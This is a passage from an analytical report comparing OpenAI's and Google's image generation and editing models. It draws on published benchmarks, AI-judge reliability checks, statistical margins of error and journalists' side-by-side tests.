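To save money, Abraham and colleagues ran GPT Image 2 at its low quality setting and Nano Banana Pro at a modest 1K resolution. The low setting may have lowered GPT Image 2's scores a lot, because OpenAI's previous model was far less accurate at low quality than at medium in a test of written mathematics described below. The results for three and six rules come from only 25 prompts each. Nano Banana Pro returned no picture for 185 of 1,018 requests. This doesn't seem to have affected the single-rule test, for which Abraham and colleagues count 710 pictures from each model.

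GPT Image 2 can do much better when prompts set explicit constraints. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports that it was 86.9% accurate on prompts about properties such as number, position and size, and 80.0% accurate on those that specify a number of objects. The next-best model, OpenAI's small GPT Image 1 Mini, scored 26.4% overall. The comparison included no Nano Banana models.

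### The hardest prompts

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) introduced 801 prompts designed to make the best image models fail. One prompt is for an image of a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun, and another is for 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict accuracy of any image model, at 23.9%. Nano Banana 2 scored 12.4% and GPT Image 2 10.2%.

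| Strict accuracy by type of task | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 20.8% | 19.5% | 41.5% |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 17.5% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Instructions that defy common sense | 14.0% | 13.4% | 27.8% |
| Space and 3D | 10.1% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Consistency across the picture | 8.8% | 15.9% | 24.4% |
| Physics | 6.1% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
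| Hidden calculations | 5.6% | 16.2% | 38.1% |
| World knowledge | 5.4% | 13.9% | 10.5% |
| Quantity and precision | 5.2% | 6.8% | 17.1% |
| **Overall** | **10.2%** | **12.4%** | **23.9%** |

With about 800 tasks and scores this low, the margin of error on the gap between two models is about three points. GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 are therefore too close to rank, while Nano Banana Pro is well ahead of both. When images that meet only some of a task's requirements get partial credit, GPT Image 2 scored 23.4, Nano Banana 2 scored 25.4 and Nano Banana Pro scored 40.0.

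The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains dice. A picture that fails any of these questions gets a zero. For most of the hard questions, the judge marks its evidence on the picture. In the compass task, it draws a line along the needle and an outline around the sun, and a program checks whether the line meets the outline. If the judge can't place the marks reliably, Hu and colleagues leave that task out of the model's score.

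The marks make the judge far more accurate. On 117 hard questions, its answers matched those of human annotators 68.4% of the time without the marks and 91.5% with them. Over all 365 questions in the human check, they matched 95.3% of the time.

The choice of prompts is a more serious problem for the ranking. Hu and colleagues kept tasks that were hard for a group of five models, which included GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 but not Nano Banana Pro. They acknowledge that this may have lowered the five models' scores. They also targeted GPT Image 2 in particular by writing sample prompts that exposed its typical failures and using them to guide the AI agent that proposed tasks. They told the agent to avoid several kinds of task, such as arranging eight objects according to a list of positions, because GPT Image 2 could already do them. GPT Image 2 got all nine samples of these excluded tasks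 right, while Seedream failed eight.

GenOlympiad is therefore better evidence of what GPT Image 2 can't do than of how far it trails. Selection probably doesn't explain all of Nano Banana Pro's lead, since GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst was also outside the group of five and scored only 14.9%. But Sunburst is a successor to GPT Image 2 and may share many of its weaknesses.

### Rewriting the prompt

Hu and colleagues then used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the prompts before giving them to GPT Image 2.5. The image model's strict accuracy rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, above Nano Banana Pro's score on the original prompts.

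This suggests that many of the errors arise before any drawing starts. To draw 23 dice that add up to 131, a model first has to find numbers with that total. A language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives will do, so the image model only has to draw them. More elaborate wording doesn't seem to be enough, since PromptEnhancer-32B, a model made for improving image prompts, raised the score only to 15.1%.

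Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol draw the pictures itself by writing code for a web page. Comparing those results with the rewritten prompts gives a rough idea of what the image model still gets wrong once a language model has done the thinking:

| Strict accuracy by type of task | GPT Image 2.5, original prompts | GPT Image 2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, drawing with code |
|---|---|---|---|
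| Hidden calculations | 6.5% | 55.8% | 53.3% |
| Text | 30.4% | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| Consistency across the picture | 9.8% | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| Physics | 8.1% | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2% | 24.3% | 31.6% |
| World knowledge | 6.8% | 17.8% | 26.0% |
| Instructions that defy common sense | 23.0% | 33.0% | 32.2% |
| Symbols | 20.5% | 30.4% | 42.3% |
| Space and 3D | 18.4% | 12.5% | 28.2% |
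| **Overall** | **14.9%** | **33.0%** | **37.5%** |

On hidden calculations and text, the image model did about as well with rewritten prompts as the language model did with code, so drawing was probably not the main obstacle. On 3D tasks, rewriting the prompts didn't help and drawing with code worked much better, so the image model seems to have trouble putting things in the right place even when the prompt is clear. The results on world knowledge are harder to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web when it drew with code.

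The study did not test rewriting with GPT Image 2. It might also help that model, which scored even lower than GPT Image 2.5 on hidden calculations. Users of ChatGPT's thinking mode, which plans first, may see fewer of these errors than the benchmark scores suggest.

### Exam diagrams

GPT Image 2 did much better on tasks that resemble drawing questions in school and university exams. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 of these tasks in ten subjects, including chemistry, geography and music. Each task comes with a reference picture and about seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. To count as correct, a picture must pass every question and have almost no faults in spelling, logic or readability.

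Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2% on strict accuracy, and GPT Image 1.5 scored 42.5%. Hu and colleagues cite a later score of 74.6% for GPT Image 2. That is 4.4 points above Nano Banana Pro, just outside the margin of error of about four points for 1,000 tasks, and 32 points above GPT Image 1.5, OpenAI's previous model.

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the pictures. Five experts also rated 250 pictures by an older OpenAI model, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5's partial-credit scores. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.83.

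GPT Image 2 may have done well here and badly on GenOlympiad because the prompts differed. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with precise, explicit requirements for the drawing, while Hu and colleagues left out part of the answer so that the model had to work it out.

### Scientific illustrations

GPT Image 2 put more of the right content into scientific figures than Nano Banana Pro did, but also more content that didn't belong. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) is a benchmark based on 1,300 illustrations from journals in the Nature family. Experts with PhDs wrote a prompt for each illustration, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote a structured version of each prompt.

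The benchmark breaks each figure down into labels, pictured objects, relations between them (such as arrows) and layout. A model gets credit for following instructions when it draws what the prompt requires. It gets credit for enrichment when it adds something that the prompt left out but the original figure contains. Anything else counts as unsupported and lowers its precision:

precision = 1 − unsupported elements / all elements drawn

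The benchmark works this out separately for labels, objects and relations, and averages the three.

| Measure, from 0 to 1 | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.664 | 0.629 |
| Following instructions, labels only | 0.389 | 0.333 |
| Enrichment | 0.334 | 0.281 |
| Precision | 0.703 | 0.733 |
| Precision with experts' prompts | 0.716 | 0.713 |
| Precision with structured prompts | 0.690 | 0.752 |

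GPT Image 2 scored highest of nine models for following instructions and for enrichment. It was less precise than Nano Banana Pro only on the structured prompts, and the two were level on the prompts as the experts wrote them. With the structured prompts, Nano Banana Pro added less unsupported material and GPT Image 2 added more.

A model loses precision when it adds a detail missing from both the prompt and the original figure, even if the detail is correct, so an unsupported element isn't always a mistake. But labels are a weak point for both models, since about half of the labels each one drew were unsupported.

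GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 judged the figures. Three experts also rated 1,080 of them, and their scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with GPT-5.4's on the three measures. The tests took place in April 2026 with the API's default settings, which for GPT Image 2 means "auto" quality.

### Written reasoning inside an image

An image can contain legible text that makes no sense. In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, Hong and Zhou (2026) asked image models to answer questions by drawing a page with the full working on it. They used 500 competition mathematics problems, 300 questions about a passage of text and 400 school science questions. They also gave these questions to two language models that answer in ordinary text, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-8B.

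In the table, the first number is the share of correct answers and the second is the share of valid steps in the working.

| Questions | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana (2025) | GPT-5.2, text only | Qwen3-8B, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72.8% / 84.5% | 76.1% / 41.9% | 93.4% / 96.9% | 83.8% / 91.7% |
| Reading | 82.6% / 90.1% | 80.2% / 43.8% | 87.0% / 93.6% | 79.0% / 82.1% |
| School science | 96.5% / 93.1% | 98.1% / 31.9% | 98.8% / 99.4% | 95.3% / 94.7% |

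GPT Image 2 showed more reliable reasoning steps than any other image model in the study. The original Nano Banana got slightly more of the mathematics and science answers right, but most of the steps it showed were invalid. The study did not include Nano Banana Pro or Nano Banana 2, so it provides little evidence about Google's current models.

GPT Image 2 was well behind GPT-5.2 in mathematics and also got fewer answers right than Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two language models. It beat Qwen3-8B on the reading questions.

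Some of the errors come from drawing the text incorrectly. When Hong and Zhou asked the models to copy Wikipedia passages of up to 512 words, GPT Image 2 got about 5% of characters wrong, enough to give it a word error rate of 28%. The software that read the images may have caused some of these errors. But Hong and Zhou also found wrong steps written in legible text, which can't be explained by poor lettering.

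Raising the quality setting from low to medium increased GPT Image 1.5's share of correct answers on the mathematics problems from 1.1% to 52.0%. Hong and Zhou don't name a setting for GPT Image 2.

GPT-5.2 marked the answers, including its own, which could have raised its score. Hong and Zhou's check against human judgement covered only whether the text was legible, and only in pictures by other models. The comparison between image models is probably more reliable than the exact gap between GPT Image 2 and GPT-5.2.

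### Why a model can win votes and lose these tests

Hu and colleagues found that models with high scores on public voting sites also tended to score well for correctness on GenOlympiad. Nano Banana Pro was an exception, scoring much higher on the benchmark than its middling rank in the votes would suggest.

One reason is that looks decide the vote whenever two pictures are equally right or equally wrong. Suppose people voted on GenOlympiad's prompts and always noticed when only one of the two pictures was correct. GPT Image 2 is right 10.2% of the time and Nano Banana Pro 23.9%. If their successes are independent, the possible outcomes are:

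- only GPT Image 2 is right: 0.102 × 0.761 ≈ 8%
- only Nano Banana Pro is right: 0.239 × 0.898 ≈ 21%
- both are right or both are wrong: about 71%

If voters prefer the look of GPT Image 2's picture two times out of three in the last case, it wins with 8% + ⅔ × 71%, or about 55%, of all votes, even though its rival was right more than twice as often.

Real voters also miss mistakes, which would further help the better-looking model. GPT Image 2 failed one of Hu and colleagues' sample prompts, a prompt for exactly 37 red sweets on a table, but few people comparing two such pictures would count the sweets.

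Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's pictures look better. Hu and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-4.1, rate pictures for beauty out of 10. GPT Image 2.5 averaged 5.51 and Nano Banana Pro 5.08, although Nano Banana Pro was right far more often. The language model GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code, had a strict accuracy of 40.5% but a beauty score of only 4.61.

Extra detail can have the same effect. A scientific figure with more labels and arrows may look more thorough to a voter, but unsupported labels and arrows lower its precision.

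Strict scoring also turns small differences into large ones. If a model meets each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* of them with probability

pⁿ

If a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets about 60% of pictures with ten requirements completely right. At 90%, it gets only 35%. In Abraham and colleagues' test, GPT Image 2 passed 58% of prompts with one rule. The same calculation predicts that it would pass about 20% with three rules (0.58³), which matches its actual result. Nano Banana Pro passed 85% with one rule, which predicts 61% with three, but it passed only 48%, so combining rules was harder for it than the calculation assumes.

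## Benchmark tests of image editing

GPT Image 2 did best on everyday edits, where it was usually about level with ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and ahead of Nano Banana Pro. Its results were mixed on edits that require reasoning. It scored slightly higher than Google's models in geoscience but lower than both in a larger reasoning test, mainly because it failed most of the logic puzzles.

### What an editing benchmark measures

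In an editing benchmark, a model gets one or more pictures and an instruction, and a judge checks whether the result makes the requested change, leaves everything else as it was, and looks plausible. For example, if a picture shows a room with a clock at three and the instruction is to show the room an hour later, the clock must read four. The wallpaper and furniture should stay the same, and the new clock hands should look plausible, without blur or distortion.

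The first two aims can conflict, because a model can preserve a picture perfectly by not editing it. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found a milder case of this. On edits to people's actions and interactions, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 preserved pictures better than any of the 14 other model versions, scoring 3.975 out of 5. But it scored only 3.640 for making the requested change, compared with 4.376 for GPT Image 2.

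Some benchmarks average the criteria, so a beautiful picture can make up for a missed instruction. Others report strict accuracy, which doesn't allow this.

### Geoscience

*GeoR-Bench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on edits to satellite images, maps and scientific diagrams. The benchmark, released in May by researchers at two Chinese universities, has 440 tasks in six fields. Many instructions leave the model to infer the change. For example, a model may have to show how a river delta will grow, with no hint that new channels should branch out towards the sea.

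One type of task is to locate an earthquake. A seismometer reading gives the distance to the earthquake but not the direction, so each station puts it somewhere on a circle. Suppose the earthquake was 50 km from station A, 60 km from station B and 80 km from station C. B is 90 km east and 40 km north of A, and C is 30 km east and 120 km north of A. The circles around A and B cross at two points, but only one of these is also on C's circle. It is 30 km east and 40 km north of A:

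- distance from A: √(30² + 40²) = 50
- distance from B: √(60² + 0²) = 60
- distance from C: √(0² + 80²) = 80

The model has to convert these distances to the map's scale and draw the circles. The judge gives points for reasoning if the circles have the right radii and meet in the right place. It deducts points for consistency, this benchmark's name for preservation, if the model also shifts the coastline, and for quality if the map is blurred.

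| Measure | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, out of 100 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Consistency, out of 100 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 96.3 |
| Image quality, out of 100 | 71.8 | 75.4 | 72.0 |
| **Strict accuracy** | **42.7%** | **39.2%** | **35.0%** |
| Ice and snow | 54.3% | 40.0% | 34.3% |
| Water | 52.5% | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| Maps and spatial geometry | 52.4% | 45.2% | 35.7% |
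| Earth's crust | 41.9% | 48.4% | 41.9% |
| Atmosphere and oceans | 35.3% | 26.5% | 20.6% |
| Landforms | 20.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

The last six rows show strict accuracy by field. Nano Banana Pro preserved images best of all 21 models, but all three scored so highly on preservation that reasoning mattered more.

GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana 2 is too small to be certain. The percentages for each field suggest that only about 222 tasks were scored, half the stated total. For example, every model's accuracy on landforms is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be with 40 tasks. On that count, GPT Image 2 made 95 correct edits, Nano Banana 2 made 87 and Nano Banana Pro made 78. The margin of error on the gap between two models is up to nine points with 222 tasks, and would still be six or seven with 440, so only GPT Image 2's 7.7-point lead over Nano Banana Pro might be larger than chance would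 produce.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored reasoning and consistency. On 48 pictures, its reasoning scores differed from the experts' average by about 12 points out of 100, a smaller gap than for OpenAI's GPT-5 or an Alibaba model. Its scores are unlikely to be strongly biased towards Google, since they put OpenAI's GPT Image 2 first.

Zheng and colleagues also rewrote some of the prompts as explicit instructions. Nano Banana Pro's strict accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.3%, while GPT Image 2's rose only from 42.7% to 45.3%. Nano Banana Pro could apparently make the edits just as well when told what to change. GPT Image 2's advantage was in inferring what should change, which is surprising given its poor results on the hidden calculations in GenOlympiad.

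### Time, cause, space and logic

In a broader test from October, both Google models scored higher than GPT Image 2. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 58 editing systems on RISEBench++, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in English and Chinese. The judge marks each edit from 1 to 5 on the three criteria, and an edit counts as correct only if it gets full marks on all of them. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst came first on the English tasks with 56.6%, followed by Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2.

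| Type of reasoning | Tasks | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time, such as how a scene will age | 200 | 59.5% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Cause and effect | 200 | 64.5% | 67.0% | 71.0% |
| Space, such as a view from another angle | 200 | 60.5% | 45.0% | 51.5% |
| Logic, such as puzzles and patterns | 200 | 15.0% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| Counterfactuals, such as altered laws of physics | 100 | 58.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
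| Chains of three to five edits | 100 | 21.0% | 30.0% | 38.0% |
| **Overall** | **1,000** | **47.8%** | **50.8%** | **54.6%** |

Logic decides most of the order. It makes up a fifth of the tasks, so it accounts for 4.2 of the 6.8 points between GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro:

0.2 × (36.0 − 15.0) = 4.2

The chains of edits widen the gap by another 1.7 points, while GPT Image 2's better spatial reasoning narrows it by 1.8. Without the logic tasks, GPT Image 2 would have scored 56.0% and Nano Banana 2 56.4%, with Nano Banana Pro still ahead at about 59%.

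Some logic tasks, such as mazes and board games, come with a stated rule. GPT Image 2 solved 21.1% of these and Nano Banana Pro solved 41.5%. In the others, the model has to discover a pattern and continue it or find the odd one out. GPT Image 2 solved 5.2% of those, compared with 13.0% for Nano Banana 2 and 27.3% for Nano Banana Pro.

On cause-and-effect tasks that need only everyday knowledge, GPT Image 2 scored around 76%, about level with both Google models. On those that need knowledge of physics, chemistry or another subject, it scored 55.0%, while Nano Banana 2 scored 66.3% and Nano Banana Pro 67.5%.

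With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error on the gap between two models is at most about 4.4 points. Nano Banana Pro led GPT Image 2 by more than that, but Nano Banana 2 led it by only three points. The order was the same with Chinese instructions, with Nano Banana Pro at 51.4%, Nano Banana 2 at 51.0% and GPT Image 2 at 46.9%. This makes Nano Banana 2's lead somewhat more believable, although the Chinese test used the same tasks.

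Two of Google's Gemini models scored the edits. Four people also scored 200 edits, and the rank correlation between their scores and the Gemini models' was 0.84 for following the instruction, 0.61 for preservation and 0.41 for plausibility. All 200 edits came from Nano Banana Pro and an Alibaba model, so the check can't show whether the Gemini models score OpenAI's pictures as fairly as Google's. Sunburst's first place suggests that any bias towards Google is not large.

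Yang and colleagues also tested how much planning could help a weaker editor, FLUX.2 Klein 9B. It scored 12.9% on its own and 40.5% when GPT-5.1 worked out the result first. Adding software tools and a model that checked the results raised the score to 48.0%, about the same as GPT Image 2 alone. On logic tasks, planning raised its score only from 0.5% to 14.0%, and the tools then raised it to 32.0%. The tools include puzzle solvers and programs that draw exact lines, so some of the difficulty probably lies in drawing a solution precisely. Yang and colleagues tested GPT Image 2 through the API and don't mention giving it similar help, so ChatGPT's thinking mode might do better.

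### Why an earlier test gave a different order

GPT Image 2 narrowly beat Nano Banana Pro in a table from June, but the older GPT Image 1.5 beat them both. Bian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published the table in *RS-Gen* to compare these models with a system they had built at the phone maker Xiaomi. They used RISEBench, the predecessor of RISEBench++. It has 360 tasks, each with only one source picture, and doesn't include counterfactuals or chains of edits. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the results.

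The table compares the two tests on the four types of reasoning they share. The first number in each pair is from the original test and the second is from RISEBench++ in English.

| Type of reasoning | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 57.6% / 57.5% | 45.9% / 59.5% | 43.5% / 63.0% |
| Cause and effect | 62.2% / 62.5% | 66.7% / 64.5% | 63.3% / 71.0% |
| Space | 62.0% / 39.5% | 50.0% / 60.5% | 48.0% / 51.5% |
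| Logic | 21.2% / 8.0% | 34.1% / 15.0% | 37.6% / 36.0% |
| **All four** | **51.4% / 41.9%** | **49.4% / 49.9%** | **48.3% / 55.4%** |

Nano Banana Pro leads GPT Image 2 by 5.5 points on RISEBench++ even without the two new types of task, so they are not the main reason for the different order. Nano Banana Pro's score for time rose by almost 20 points between the tests. Its score for logic barely changed, while both OpenAI models lost more than half of theirs.

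The entire ranking in the smaller test could be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 185 correct edits out of 360 for GPT Image 1.5, 178 for GPT Image 2 and 174 for Nano Banana Pro. Only 3.1 percentage points separate first from third, while the margin of error on the gap between two models is up to seven points with this many tasks.

The change of judge may also matter, because OpenAI's models did relatively well with an OpenAI judge and Google's with Google judges, which could be a sign of bias on either side. But the tasks changed too, so the two effects are hard to separate without scoring the same pictures with both judges. When Yang and colleagues compared possible judges with people, GPT-4.1's overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human scores, and Gemini 3 Flash's had 0.85. The closer match with human scores and the larger number of tasks make RISEBench++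 the better guide.

GPT Image 1.5 ranked first on strict accuracy, which requires a model to carry out the instruction and preserve the rest of the picture, because of its lead in preservation. Bian and colleagues report that it scored 92.5 out of 100 for preservation, ahead of GPT Image 2 at 89.3 and Nano Banana Pro at 85.5. For carrying out the instruction, it scored 69.7, below GPT Image 2 at 73.8 and Nano Banana Pro at 77.0. On RISEBench++, GPT Image 2 clearly outscored its predecessor, 47.8% to 40.6%.

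### Everyday edits

*Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Swift-Image, the researchers' own small model, with the leading models on six editing tests.

| Test | GPT Image 2 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEdit, out of 10 | 8.69 | 8.63 | 7.73 |
| ImgEdit, out of 5 | 4.74 | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| REDEdit, out of 5 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.42 |
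| CPI-General, out of 5 | 4.64 | 4.63 | 4.47 |
| CPI-Practical, out of 5 | 4.69 | 4.72 | 4.58 |
| CPI-Intelligent, out of 5 | 4.77 | 4.70 | 4.68 |

GPT Image 2 was first in five of the tests and Seedream in one, but most of the gaps between the two were tiny. Hu, Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, and a gap of 0.01 or 0.03 on a five-point scale can't support a ranking. Nano Banana Pro was third in every test, usually by a larger gap.

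The requests in CPI-Intelligent need knowledge or planning and cover eight subject areas. GPT Image 2 led in seven, but in the eighth, geography and history, it scored lowest of the three models, with 4.47 to Nano Banana Pro's 4.59 and Seedream's 4.63.

Developers of editing models created several of these tests. The Step1X-Edit developers made GEdit, the FireRed-Image-Edit developers made REDEdit, and the CPI tests share authors with Swift-Image. The tests may therefore suit their creators' models, but there is no obvious reason they would favour one of these three rivals over another.

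The scores are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out. Harder requests would help, and WeGenEditBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, uses much longer ones. Its instructions for editing a single picture average 79 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 10 to 16 in GEdit, ImgEdit and one other test. These longer instructions often ask for several changes and list things to leave alone.

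The benchmark has 2,740 tasks, each with a checklist of requirements. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro goes through the checklist before it gives scores from 0 to 5. For a single picture, these combine as

overall = 0.6 × change + 0.2 × preservation + 0.2 × quality − (5 − task score) / 4

where the task score covers rules specific to that kind of edit. In one example, a model turned some boots silver but missed a ceramic ornament that should also have changed. It got 5 for preservation and 5 for quality, but only 2 for the change and 0 for the task:

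0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 − 5 / 4 = 1.95

Requests about text and requests with several source pictures have their own formulas.

| Kind of edit | Tasks | GPT Image 2 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture | 1,008 | 4.076 | 4.029 | 3.882 |
| Text in a picture | 1,000 | 4.132 | 4.291 | 4.116 |
| Several source pictures | 732 | 4.138 | 4.095 | 3.877 |

He and colleagues advise readers to treat very small gaps as ties. If scores typically vary by about one point from task to task, the margin of error on the gap between two models is about 0.09 for the first two rows and 0.10 for the third. GPT Image 2 and Seedream would then tie on single pictures and on several pictures, both ahead of Nano Banana Pro. Seedream would clearly lead on text, where GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro would tie.

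GPT Image 2 was weak on text partly because it changed things it should have left alone. It scored 4.031 for preserving the other text, compared with Seedream's 4.327. When a text task also called for changes to the rest of the picture, GPT Image 2 made those changes better than Seedream (4.604 to 4.362) but was worse at preserving what should have stayed the same (3.919 to 4.207). Such unwanted changes matter to someone who wants to correct one word on a finished poster.

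GPT Image 2's lead over Nano Banana Pro with several source pictures matches the results from Arena's votes and MIEScore's trained raters. The lead may not extend to tasks that also need reasoning. RISEBench++ appears to include 78 tasks with more than one source picture. GPT Image 2 got 34 of them right in English, and the two Google models got 35 each.

Most of the WeGenEditBench researchers work at Tencent, which makes HunyuanImage, or did the research there. A version of HunyuanImage ranked first among the openly available models and scored close to Nano Banana Pro on single pictures. Three experts checked a random tenth of the tasks. A Google model again scored the results, and Google's entry came third in all three groups.

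GPT Image 2 made serious mistakes on many tasks where its average score was high. It scored at least 4 out of 5 on 644 of the single-picture tasks, but badly failed at least one checklist item in 315 of them (49%). On 280 tasks that required changes to both the text and the picture, it met every requirement only 25.0% of the time, compared with 27.1% for Seedream.

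## Reviewers' side-by-side tests

Journalists and bloggers who gave GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 the same prompts usually preferred GPT Image 2, though not by much. Across six comparisons that judged each prompt separately, GPT Image 2 won 17 rounds, Nano Banana 2 won 12, and five were ties or too close to call. GPT Image 2's strongest results were in lettering and design, while Nano Banana 2 won most of the rounds that asked for a realistic photograph.

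### The verdicts

In late April 2026, Amanda Caswell gave GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 seven prompts each for Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs. Nano Banana*. GPT Image 2 won 4–3. In Caswell's earlier Tom's Guide test, *I just tested the new ChatGPT Images vs. Google Nano Banana*, Google beat OpenAI's previous image model 5–2.

The technology site ZDNET also reversed its ranking. According to Developments Today's *OpenAI’s latest image model appears to have closed a major gap*, ChatGPT scored 97% and Google's model 85% in ZDNET's nine tests of 27 April. In similar tests in December 2025, ChatGPT had scored 74% and Google's model 93%. ChatGPT lost some of its December points by refusing prompts about pop culture, so part of its gain may come from fewer refusals.

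TechRadar published three comparisons, and ChatGPT won all of them. For *I compared ChatGPT Images 2.0 and Google’s Nano Banana 2*, published in late April, Eric Hal Schwartz edited photographs with both models. GPT Image 2 won three of the four rounds and drew the other. His *I tested Meta's new AI image generator against ChatGPT and Nano Banana*, published on 13 July, added a model from Meta and used five new prompts. He ranked ChatGPT first overall and thought it clearly lost only once, to Meta.

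Graham Barlow ran the third comparison after Reddit users complained that Nano Banana 2 had got worse. In TechRadar's *‘Now, almost every image looks flat or cartoonish’*, published on 5 August, he preferred ChatGPT's pictures of a dragon and of a couple in a café. He judged the two pictures of a full English breakfast to be close.

Google's best result came on 6 May in eWeek, where Ticong (2026) gave Nano Banana 2 four of six rounds in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Nano Banana 2*. The photography site PhotoWorkout scored the two models level on 22 April in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 vs Gemini Nano Banana 2*, with two wins each and two ties. Paulo Vargas named no winner among OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's models in *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, which Digital Trends published in July.

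The news site Decrypt compared GPT Image 2 with Nano Banana 2 in eight rounds. GPT Image 2 won the rounds for painting, signature design, dense lettering and editing a room. Nano Banana 2 won those for a realistic portrait, anime and spatial layout. The two tied on a timeline that required research.

| Comparison | Date (2026) | Rounds | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Tied or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
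| PhotoWorkout | 22 April | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tom's Guide | late April | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| TechRadar, photo edits | late April | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Ticong | 6 May | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| TechRadar, Barlow's test | 5 August | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Decrypt | before September | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **34** | **17** | **12** | **5** |

The table leaves out ZDNET's tests because only their total scores are known, and the two July comparisons because they didn't name a winner between OpenAI and Google for every prompt.

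The balance changes a lot with the type of task:

| Type of task | Rounds | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 | Tied or close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering, design and information graphics | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Spatial layout | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paintings, illustrations and imagined scenes | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Realistic photographs made from text | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Edits to a supplied photograph | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

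Some rounds could fit in two rows. Caswell's cutaway drawing of a giant pocket watch, for example, tested spatial layout but also contained labels.

### Lettering and layout

Reviewers report GPT Image 2's strength with text more often than any other finding. PhotoWorkout asked for a magazine cover with a particular title, tagline and issue line. GPT Image 2 printed all three correctly and added nothing. Nano Banana 2 made a polished cover but invented four extra headlines.

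PhotoWorkout's other design task was an infographic about camera exposure, with three icons arranged in a triangle and an example value under each. GPT Image 2 drew the triangle and joined the icons with lines. Nano Banana 2 got the icons and values right but stacked them vertically. This is one of the clearest results in the press tests because readers can check it without relying on the reviewer's taste.

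In TechRadar's July test, Schwartz asked for an Instagram post advertising a garden party, with the event's name and time. He thought ChatGPT built the lettering into the design much better than its rivals did, and that Google's version looked like a framed flyer. Caswell asked for 12 glass bottles on an old pharmacist's shelf, each with a handwritten label for a different made-up remedy. She gave that round to GPT Image 2 for its lighting and legible text, but didn't report whether either model had drawn 12 bottles.

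GPT Image 2's one loss in this group came in Ticong's test. She asked for the top part of a business website, with text on the left and an illustration on the right. Nano Banana 2 drew that, while GPT Image 2 drew a fuller landing page with a navigation menu and pictures of dashboards.

Vargas also had trouble with a poster for an imaginary "Bad Wi-Fi Café". All three models eventually produced readable text, but ChatGPT took more than three minutes, failed three times and worked only after he started a new chat. The fault may have been in the app, in which case testers using the API would not see it.

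Reviewers have tested Nano Banana Pro less often. BestHub summarises a blogger's comparison in which Pro made typographical errors in a perfume advertisement, while GPT Image 2 rendered the small print cleanly. Pro placed Westminster Bridge and the roads more accurately on a satellite map of London. The summary is weak evidence because it is a condensed copy of someone else's article.

Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026) repeats a questionable report that text accuracy is 99% for GPT Image 2 and roughly 94% for Google's model. Its writer, Stephen Toback, disagrees with the 99%, but his example concerns architecture, not text. GPT Image 2 drew a breezeway that image models almost always miss, but it also added a building that doesn't exist. Hong and Zhou's copying test is a better guide to spelling accuracy.

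### Additions to the brief

Reviewers disagree about which model is more likely to add unrequested details. Ticong found that GPT Image 2 added them twice, on the web page and in a picture of a rainy café window. Caswell likewise concluded that Nano Banana 2 "doesn't over-engineer". But PhotoWorkout found that Nano Banana 2 made up headlines, and in Schwartz's July test it added text to a drinks can whose wording he had specified.

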